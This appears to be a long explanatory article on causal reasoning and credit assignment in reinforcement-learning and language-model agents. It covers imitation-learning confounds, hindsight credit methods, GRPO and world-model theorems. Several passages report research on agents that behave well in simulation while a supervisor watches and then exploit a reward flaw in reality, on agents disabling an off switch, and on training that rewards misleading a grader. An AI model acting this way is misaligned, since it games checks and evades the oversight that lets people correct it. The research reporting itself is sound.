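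The same paper gives an example from sport. Players shoot only when they are healthy and close to the goal, and half of these shots go in. An injured player's shot would never go in. A coach who can't tell which players are injured sees half of all close shots score, and so expects the same after ordering every player near the goal to shoot. If half of those players are injured, only a quarter of the shots will score. A player who knows their own health doesn't make this mistake.

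On this account, learning from someone else's experience is safe if the learner can see everything the other person acted on. The paper cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned from the games of human masters. Go has no hidden information, so the board shows what each move leads to. Predicting who wins is harder, because a strong player picks better moves and also plays better afterwards. A learner that doesn't know the players' strength could give one move too much credit for the win.

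### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. One way to build an agent is to train such a model on records of an expert's actions and their results, then have it act by sampling from its predictions of what the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail even when the model predicts the records perfectly.

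In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that P(prize|a) = 1, whichever box is opened. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty, but it is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

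The remedy is to stop counting the model's own action as evidence about the hidden fact. Call the hidden fact θ and the result of the action o. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle term is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert chose. When the model chose without knowing θ, the action is an intervention, and the term drops out:

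P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The model still learns from what it finds in the box. Before it looks, it now gives the prize a probability of one half.

A second example shows that the extra term can reverse the effect of evidence. A slot machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. That result should multiply the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any one other arm, by 1/3 (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). The odds therefore double, so the losing pull raises the probability the model assigns to arm 3 being the best.

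Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same bad arm 19 times for 5 rewards. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs. Three runs per method are too few to measure anything, but the results match what the arithmetic predicts.

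Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the problem because its formulas treat the action as an input rather than a random variable, so the agent infers nothing about the world from its own choice. The problem can return if a designer uses a sequence model to predict which action goes with a high reward. In the lever records, 74% of rewarded trials include a press, so the model would usually press. Ortega and colleagues warn about conditioning on desired results in general, because wanting a reward is not evidence that the machine is warm.

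Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching" to train a model that treats its own actions correctly. The model acts, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The training loss penalizes the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, while the model's own action goes into its memory. The expert has to be present. If the model opens box 2 and the expert in a recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with box 2 may come from a trial with the prize somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings alone are generally not enough without assumptions about the hidden causes. They expect the problem to be negligible where observations soon reveal the hidden fact, and serious where observations stay ambiguous and the model can't gather more of them.

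### Imitators that pick up the wrong cue

Even when nothing is hidden, an imitator can mistake which of the things it sees made the expert act. This is another form of the causal confusion that Dreamer 4's designers guarded against. Researchers identified it in behavioral cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the current observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions very well. But it drives badly, because the light stays off until it brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered in its images drives well.

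The previous action is often a misleading cue of this kind. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames, the rule "do what you did in the last frame" is right 98% of the time. An imitator that follows this rule and starts out not braking will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

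De Haan and colleagues tested it on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but let one of each pair also see the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. But the network that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse than the other network even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

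They also cite earlier results by Wang and others on driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but when driving it covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other network, and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low prediction error on demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has learned the reasons for the expert's actions.

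De Haan and colleagues look for the true causes by experiment. They train one network that can act on any set of features in the observation while ignoring the others. They then run it with different sets in the real environment and use a regression to estimate which features raise or lower the total reward. The regression is necessary because n features allow 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, which is over a billion for just 30 features. On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong and one other Atari game, it raised the score to that of a comparable network that had never seen the extra number. The researchers had planted the misleading cues in these tests, and they left realistic driving to future work.

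Other papers look for remedies that need less trial and error. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which each demonstration starts and uses the results to decide which features to hide. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human players looked.

Reward models can also suffer from causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. Even with many comparisons, the program failed to identify what people were rewarding. An agent trained on such a reward model would pursue the wrong feature, even if it predicted the effects of its actions well.

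### When records are enough

The lever records become informative again if someone adds a column for the temperature. The effect of pressing is then

P(r|do(press)) = Σ P(r | press, temperature) × P(temperature),

which weights each temperature by how often it occurs, and not by how often the operator pressed at that temperature. The result is 0.5. The records don't need to include everything the operator thought about, only enough to account for whatever influenced both the pressing and the reward.

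Sometimes an action's effect can be worked out even when the confounder is hidden. Suppose the lever could affect the reward only by opening a valve, and the records include whether the valve opened. A press opens it 80% of the time, and whether it opens is unrelated to temperature. Among the pressed trials, the temperature is therefore just as likely to be warm whether the valve opened or not, so comparing the two groups isolates the valve's effect. If 74% of the trials in each group brought a reward, and the unpressed trials show no difference either, then the valve doesn't affect the reward, and neither does the lever. This method, called the front-door criterion, depends on knowing that the valve is the only route from the lever to the reward, which the records don't show.

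In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) organize the subject around causal diagrams, in which arrows show what may directly affect what. They give the agent a diagram and ask which policies it can evaluate from the data it has. For some diagrams, the agent can do this even though common causes remain hidden. For others, two environments can share a diagram and produce identical data but respond differently to the same action, so the agent has to act to find out which one it is in.

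Even then, the records can narrow the possibilities. The operator pressed in half the trials, and 74% of those brought a reward, so rewarded presses make up 0.37 of all trials. Nobody knows what a press would have done in the other half. P(r|do(press)) is 0.37 if pressing would never have brought a reward in those trials, and 0.87 if it always would have. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.13 to 0.63 for not pressing. The ranges overlap, so the records aren't enough to determine which action is better, but an agent could rule out values outside these ranges before its first trial.

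Bareinboim and colleagues treat this combination of records and later experiments as a separate learning problem. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) presents a method and a proof that it remains correct when the people in the records acted on hidden information. The records reduce the number of trials an agent needs, though with enough experience of its own it would get the right answer without them.

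Some causal questions remain open even after unlimited experiments. Suppose an agent receives a reward half the time whether or not it presses a lever. The lever may be disconnected, or each press may reverse the outcome, producing a reward in trials that would have had none and preventing one in the rest. Both explanations fit the observed rates. But if a reward has just followed a press, it would have come without the press only if the lever is disconnected. Answering such questions about a particular past trial, including which action produced a delayed reward, requires assumptions about the mechanism as well as knowledge of its average effects.

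### Learning how to experiment

A learner can also use records to learn how to find causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert that faced a new system of five linked variables in each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training records, but the researchers tested the network on systems in which D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, discovered the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value.

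In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

This is compatible with what Ortega and colleagues found, because the expert here had no information hidden from the imitator. It started each episode ignorant, and its later choices followed from experiments whose results the imitator could also see. The lever operator's records contain no such experiments. Lampinen and colleagues argue that data from an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them. Text on the internet includes many reports of people changing something and seeing what happened.

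Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which it had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. After four worked examples that covered two of these properties, it could identify when the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. These problems were small and clearly defined, and the researchers still expect agents that learn by acting to do better in general.

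More recent tests let language-model agents choose their own experiments on a system. Several use the "blicket detector", which psychologists designed for children. In the version in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), some objects are blickets, and a machine turns on either when any blicket is on it (the OR rule) or only when all of them are (the AND rule). *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably work out OR rules but fail on AND rules. Adults show the same bias, while young children explore more evenly.

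Placing objects on the machine one at a time reveals every blicket under the OR rule, but under the AND rule it never turns the machine on if there are two or more blickets. The agent would then do better to start with every object on the machine and remove one at a time, since removing any blicket turns it off.

An agent can also confound its own experiments. If it presses the lever and switches on a heater at the same time, it can't tell which of the two brought the reward. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), language-model agents spend a limited budget on observations and interventions to find the direct causes of an outcome. The agents interpreted their evidence well enough but collected poor evidence. With a larger budget and better tools, they tested more candidates, but still never held the other candidates fixed while testing one.

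Another difficulty is that the answer may already be in a language model's training data. *CausaLab* (2026) addresses this with a hidden, made-up causal model that determines the properties of crystals, so an agent has to discover the relationships by experiment.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

So far, the action the agent chose has always been the action carried out. In practice, a supervisor may override a robot, or a damaged motor may do something other than what the program selected. "The effect of the action" can then mean either the effect of choosing it or the effect of executing it.

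*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to cover modified actions. The resulting modified-action Markov decision process adds P_A(a|π,s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. In the ordinary process, this probability is π(a|s).

They compare four learning algorithms. Three of them store a value for each action *as executed*, and update it toward the reward plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. They differ in which next action they use:

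- Q-learning uses the one with the highest stored value.
- Virtual Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the one that was actually executed.

The fourth, evolution strategies, stores no action values. It tries out variations of the whole policy and keeps what raises the total reward.

In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with "abort", which earns −3. After training, the algorithms behaved as follows:

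| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 3 |

Q-learning keeps getting the −3 reward because it attributes that reward to "abort", the action executed. Its value for exploiting stays at 3 because it still reflects the occasions when exploiting went ahead. Virtual Sarsa makes the same attribution. Empirical Sarsa also overrates exploiting at the moment of choice, but its value for entering reality includes the aborts that follow, so it avoids entering. Evolution strategies attribute everything that happens under a policy to that policy, including the supervisor's response, and find the policy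 that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two further tests show that neither kind of attribution is always right. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

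A designer can get both results right by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it chose while drunk, rather than the random one it carried out, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. If the agent records the executed action when the supervisor steps in, it continues to ignore the off switch.

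## Tracing a delayed reward back to the actions that earned it

In the supervisor test, the algorithms differed in which of two neighboring choices they attributed a penalty to. Most delayed rewards could depend on far more choices. A chess program gets the result only after the last move and has to work out which earlier moves affected it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

The key-to-door task is a common test of whether an agent can trace a delayed reward back to the action that earned it. At the first step, the agent can pick up a key. It then spends a long time collecting apples of varying value before reaching a door. If it has the key, it can open the door and collect a treasure. The agent has to connect the treasure to that early choice, despite the unrelated rewards from the apples in between.

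Rehn argues that a world model is useful for credit assignment as well as planning, because the agent can use it to estimate whether it would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. Most commonly used algorithms assign credit in a simpler way.

### Crediting every action with everything that followed

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy in whatever direction increases the expected return. The basic way to estimate that direction, an algorithm called REINFORCE, is

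gradient estimate = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Gₜ

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which the action taken at step t becomes more likely. After an episode with a positive return, REINFORCE raises the probability of every action the agent took, in proportion to the total reward that followed it.

This is right on average. Suppose the agent goes left or right for an apple with equal probability, and the choice has no effect on the treasure. The treasure then follows "left" as often as it follows "right", so over many episodes the pushes cancel. More generally, the average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the agent's own choices is

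Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A reward that doesn't depend on the action therefore adds nothing to the average update.

Unrelated rewards add noise. In the longest version of the key-to-door task in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023), the door is 100 steps from the key. Each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, and the treasure is worth 0.04. An agent that collects 100 apples gets about 10 from them, with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is 20 times the value of the treasure. If the agent compared its average return with and without the key, it would need about 3,200 episodes of each for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

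The usual first remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, for the reason just given. Most methods, including Dreamer, use a critic's estimate of the return, V(s), as the baseline. If the agent picks up the key half the time, subtracting a baseline of 10 cuts the variance of the update for that choice by more than 99%. But the baseline removes only the predictable part of the apples' value, so the standard deviation of 0.8 remains.

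Temporal-difference learning removes more noise by replacing most of the actual return with a prediction. The temporal-difference error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

the amount by which the next reward and the next state's value exceed what the critic expected. Suppose there is no discounting and the critic has learned that an episode is worth 10.04 with the key and 10 without it. If the agent takes the key half the time, the starting state is worth 10.02. Taking the key then produces an error of +0.02 immediately, and leaving it produces −0.02, before the agent has seen a single apple.

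However, the critic must first learn that difference of 0.04 from the same noisy rewards. Its input must also show whether the agent has the key. If the input is identical after either choice, the critic gives both states the same value, and the choice gets no credit.

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two approaches. The agent keeps a fading record of its recent actions, and each new temporal-difference error updates them all, weighting an action l steps back by (γλ)ˡ. With λ = 0 only the latest action gets credit, and with λ = 1 every earlier action does too. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, an error 100 steps after the key pickup updates that action with a weight of about 1 in 38,000. The choice of apple just before the treasure gets far more credit than the key pickup, although it made no difference. Traces assign credit by recency rather than influence, which is reasonable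 when consequences come quickly.

### Asking whether the action made a difference

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) estimates how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action, given the outcome that followed. If this probability is higher than the policy's usual probability of taking the action, the action made the outcome more likely.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Let u be a rewarding outcome, such as collecting the treasure, and let p(a|s,u) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that u came later. Then

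P(u|s,a) = p(a|s,u) × P(u|s) / π(a|s).

Dividing both sides by P(u|s) and subtracting 1 gives what Meulemans and colleagues call the contribution coefficient:

w(s,a,u) = P(u|s,a)/P(u|s) − 1 = p(a|s,u)/π(a|s) − 1.

The middle expression is the proportion by which taking the action raises the chance of the outcome, compared with following the policy. The expression on the right calculates the same number from how often the agent takes each action.

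Suppose the agent picks up the key in a quarter of its episodes, and never gets the treasure without it:

| Choice | Share of all episodes | Share of episodes with treasure | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the key | 0.25 | 1 | 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 |
| Leave the key | 0.75 | 0 | 0/0.75 − 1 = −1 |
| Go left for an apple | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0 |

The agent multiplies each later reward by the coefficient that links it to the action. If the treasure is worth 1 and the agent always opens the door when it can, the treasure appears in a quarter of episodes. The key's coefficient is 3, so the key earns an average credit of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This equals the expected reward from the treasure with the key, 1, minus the expected reward from it under the policy, 0.25. The choice of apple earns no credit for the treasure in any episode. An episode with the treasure also gives negative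 credit to leaving the key, even though the agent didn't take that action in the episode.

The agent usually has to learn p(a|s,u), by training a network to predict from the state and the later outcome which action the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this can be easier than learning to predict future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. Such a network is a narrow kind of world model. It contains information about which outcomes depend on which actions, but it can't generate a future.

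The coefficient depends on the agent's current policy. Once the agent picks up the key in 90% of episodes, the coefficient for picking it up falls to 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11. Once the agent always picks it up, the coefficient is 0, even though the treasure still depends on the key just as much. The coefficient measures how much the agent would gain by choosing the action more often, which is what it needs for learning. Like the comparisons in the previous section, the coefficient has a causal meaning only if no hidden common cause links the action to the reward.

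Harutyunyan and colleagues tested hindsight credit on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs in each:

- In a chain of five states, each step cost 1 and the end paid 1. One action moved along the chain and the other jumped to the end. An agent that used hindsight about future states learned to take the shortcut faster than a standard actor-critic agent, which combines a policy gradient with a critic.
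- In the second task, the first choice determined whether the episode ended with a reward or a penalty of 1, and the states in between looked alike. An agent that relied on value estimates three steps ahead couldn't learn the task. An agent that used full returns could, but it did worse as the researchers added random rewards along the way. Hindsight about states coped best with this noise.
- In the third, two actions usually led to different states, with average rewards of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Hindsight about states and hindsight about returns both improved on the standard method. When the researchers hid the states, only hindsight about returns still helped.

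### Which outcome to look back from

Meulemans and colleagues show that looking back from future states has a serious weakness. In the key-to-door task, the state includes whether the agent has the key, so every apple it collects while holding the key comes in a state it could reach only by picking up the key. The coefficient linking the pickup to those apples is 3, the same as for the treasure, while for apples collected without the key it is −1. These credits cancel over many episodes, since 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, but they bring back the noise the method was meant to remove. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE.

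Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), works backward from the reward itself. An apple worth 0.18 is equally common with and without the key, so its coefficient is 0.

The researchers compared the methods over 30 runs with the door 100 steps away. Given exact coefficients, COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, as fast as a method given the exact value of every action. The state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently in the time allowed. COCOA also learned fastest when each method had to learn its own coefficients or values. As the task grew from 20 steps to 100, every other method collected a smaller share of the treasure, while COCOA's share stayed fairly stable.

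Using a reward's numerical value to trace it back to earlier actions works poorly when different things earn the same value. COCOA did noticeably worse when the treasure was worth as much as one kind of apple, but a version that used learned features of the rewarding object still did well.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem: COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards, and credits an action with its immediate reward as REINFORCE does. In the paper's test, only the first of 50 steps matters, and it determines a final reward of 0.02 or −0.02. Every step before the last brings a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than the paper's method, R-HCA, which applies hindsight to immediate rewards too. In a simple choice between two actions with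 noisy rewards, the variance of the update was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA.

R-HCA doesn't have lower variance in every environment. Ramesh and colleagues found that ordinary actor-critic methods are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action. Hindsight probabilities also change whenever the policy does, so the agent generally has to learn them from fresh experience.

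Another approach is to hold luck constant. COCOA measures an action's average effect on the chance of a reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead aims to estimate what the return would have been in this episode if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. It adds information about the rest of the episode to the baseline. If the apples happened to be worth 10.8 this time, subtracting a baseline of about 10.8 makes the treasure's 0.04 much easier to detect. The added information must not reveal which action the agent took, or the baseline would cancel the credit the action deserves.

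An agent with a full world model can imagine the alternatives directly. *Look Back* (2026) tests this on simplified tasks that include key-to-door. The comparison method, RLOO, runs several episodes and compares each one's return with a baseline, the average return of the others. Replacing some of those episodes with imagined ones raised the score in one test from 82.0% to 93.6%. Branching from past states in the real simulator gave 95.8%, while COCOA's results varied much more between runs. These results cover only five runs, and the small gap between the learned model and the simulator depends on an environment simple enough to model well.

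### Splitting up the return

Return redistribution moves the reward to the steps that seem to have earned it. The best-known method is *RUDDER* (2018). *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's return and then divides the prediction among the steps. One way is to credit each step with the change it makes to the prediction. If the treasure is worth 1 and the agent takes the key a quarter of the time, the predicted reward from the treasure is 0.25 at the start and 1 after the pickup, so the pickup receives 0.75. The agent gets this credit immediately and no longer needs to carry information back over 100 steps.

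On an artificial task, a method that averaged full returns took about 3 times as long to learn as RUDDER when the reward was delayed by 10 steps, and about 19 times as long when it was delayed by 50. Q-learning took about 19 times as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and 100 times as long at a delay of 35. However, the quality of the redistribution depends on the predictor. If the network relies on a cue that merely accompanies high returns, the credit goes to the step where the cue appears.

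### One score for a whole answer

Developers often train language models on a single score per answer, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, so one score may follow thousands of actions. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), dividing the score among those tokens became a separate research problem as models began to produce long chains of reasoning.

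A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), doesn't try to divide it. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token in answer i the same credit:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Suppose a model gives eight answers of equal length and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a correct answer gets +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If a correct answer includes a mistake that the model later fixes, the tokens in that mistake also get +1.73.

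Such training can still teach the model which steps help, by comparing answers. Suppose both correct answers and one wrong answer include a check of the arithmetic. The check gets a total credit of 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about 2.9. A stock phrase that appears in all eight answers gets 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. But a useless remark that appears in the same three answers as the check would also get 2.9. With more samples, the remark should appear at the same rate in right and wrong answers, so its credit should average about zero.

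More samples don't help if the model never varies the relevant step. If every answer that restates the question also checks the arithmetic, and vice versa, the scores can't be used to tell which step helps. A step that appears in every answer gets no net credit, however necessary it is. Training also reinforces any step that raises the score, so misleading the grader into accepting a wrong answer is reinforced just as a correct calculation would be, whether or not getting high scores becomes one of the model's goals.

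The noise gets worse when a language model acts as an agent, browsing websites or using software over many turns. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that GRPO also keeps using the average score from the start of the task as its baseline, even after the agent has made progress. One remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step separately, but training one usually requires expensive human judgments.

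GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds situations that recur across several attempts at the same task and compares the results of what the agent did next. If four attempts reach the same product page, it can compare the results of buying with those of going back, leaving out everything the agent did before reaching that page.

Tan and colleagues' own method, HCAPO, adapts hindsight credit. After a successful attempt, it adds the outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions with above-average probability get extra credit in addition to the credit from GRPO. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. All four methods trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

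| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO, with a learned critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, and Tan and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. Both step-level methods clearly beat GRPO, but the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. HCAPO shortened the average WebShop attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, and its extra calculations took 8.3% of training time. A version of HCAPO that spread credit over neighboring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld.

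These gains don't show that HCAPO identifies the decisive steps. The original formula for hindsight credit divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of the actions in that attempt. Suppose this average is 0.7. A routine action with a probability of 0.95 both before and after gets a ratio of 1.36, whereas the original formula gives 1. A surprising action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gets 0.71, whereas the original formula gives 5. HCAPO may therefore favor actions that look sensible once the outcome is known over actions that changed the outcome. It also depends on the model's ability to judge its own actions, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation for small models.

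Step-level comparisons can also mislead because the result depends on everything the agent did afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of step-level credit when later events account for most of the variation. For example, if differences between actions account for a variance of 0.04 and later events for 0.12, the step-level estimate would be multiplied by 0.04/0.16, or one quarter. The paper reports consistent improvements with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead mixes whole-attempt and step-level credit according to how improbable the model's own response was. It reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

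Some methods give the agent's trainer an explicit model of consequences. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in its limited memory. A single reward per session doesn't show which tool's missing output caused a failure, so TRACER learns to predict the later costs of these decisions. It then compares the predicted cost of the actual decision with that of keeping the tool's output in full. If discarding some output saves 0.2 but raises the predicted cost from 0.1 to 0.5, the decision gets a credit of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the model failed to predict the extra cost, the same decision would earn +0.2, and that part of the training signal would encourage the agent to discard information it needs.

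## Whether capable agents must contain a world model

Many of the agents described so far are model-free and learn to act well without an explicit world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. If Brooks was right, an agent could become highly capable without learning how its actions affect its rewards.

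As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that description, so the theorem does not show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often read it that way.

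### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove something closer to what people thought the old theorem showed. In their setting, an agent makes a decision based on what it can observe and receives a utility, which serves as its reward. The environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A shift changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value or swapping its two possible values. A mixture of shifts applies each one with some probability. The agent finds out which shift has taken place but gets no chance to practice under it.

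Regret here is the gap in expected utility between the agent's policy and the best policy for the shifted environment. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift and mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The model is exact when δ = 0, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. An agent that had to detect the shift for itself would need at least as much knowledge, since its task would be harder.

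The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best choice switches. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments, and the warm machine from an earlier section works in the same way. Suppose the machine is warm half the time and pays out in 80% of warm trials and 20% of cold ones. An agent that can't see the temperature bets on whether the machine will pay out, and wins 1 if it is right. An observer who sees only the bets can work out how likely a payout is when someone forces the machine to be warm:

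1. The observer tells the agent that someone has forced the machine to be warm. The agent bets on a payout, which shows only that the chance is above one half.
2. The observer then describes a mixture. With probability q someone blocks the payout, and otherwise someone forces the machine to be warm. The chance of a payout is now (1 − q) × 0.8.
3. The observer raises q until the agent's bet switches. For an optimal agent this happens when (1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.5, which is at q = 0.375.
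4. Knowing only the switch point, the observer calculates 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

The observer can also use the switch point to tell cause from effect. The records of temperatures and payouts would look the same if payouts warmed the machine instead of warmth causing payouts. In that case, forcing the machine to be warm would leave the chance of a payout at 0.5, and the agent would switch as soon as q rose above zero. An agent that bets well after every shift must therefore have learned which one causes the other. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating such tests on other variables.

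The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. With a regret of up to 0.02, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.3625 and q = 0.3875, so the estimate could be anything from 0.784 to 0.816. Doubling the regret roughly doubles that range.

Richens and Everitt state the theorem for "almost all" environments because it has some exceptions. If a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average, the best policy doesn't depend on that variable, so nothing about it can be inferred from the agent's choices. This happens only when the environment's parameters have very precise values.

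Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that learned such a model while pursuing one objective could use it to pursue others. However, the need for a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. An agent trained only on the temperature and payout records could not learn whether warmth causes payouts, however many records it saw. The theorem implies that such an agent can't be reliable after every shift, whatever its architecture.

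The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any variable that goes on to determine the utility. The utility can depend directly on the decision, as it does in a bet. But if pressing a lever opens a valve that releases a pellet, the decision affects the reward by changing the world, and the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and Everitt exclude Markov decision processes in which the action influences the utility through the state, which rules out the can-collecting robot, the key-to-door task and nearly every other task in reinforcement learning. They expect the result to extend to such tasks because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs, but they don't prove it.

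The proof also assumes that the utility function is known. It recovers the agent's knowledge of the circumstances that affect reward, but does not show whether the agent had to learn the rule that turns circumstances and actions into reward.

### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. The agent can see the state.

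The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. A simple goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained so that the agent must complete them in order, such as reaching the charger and then searching. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

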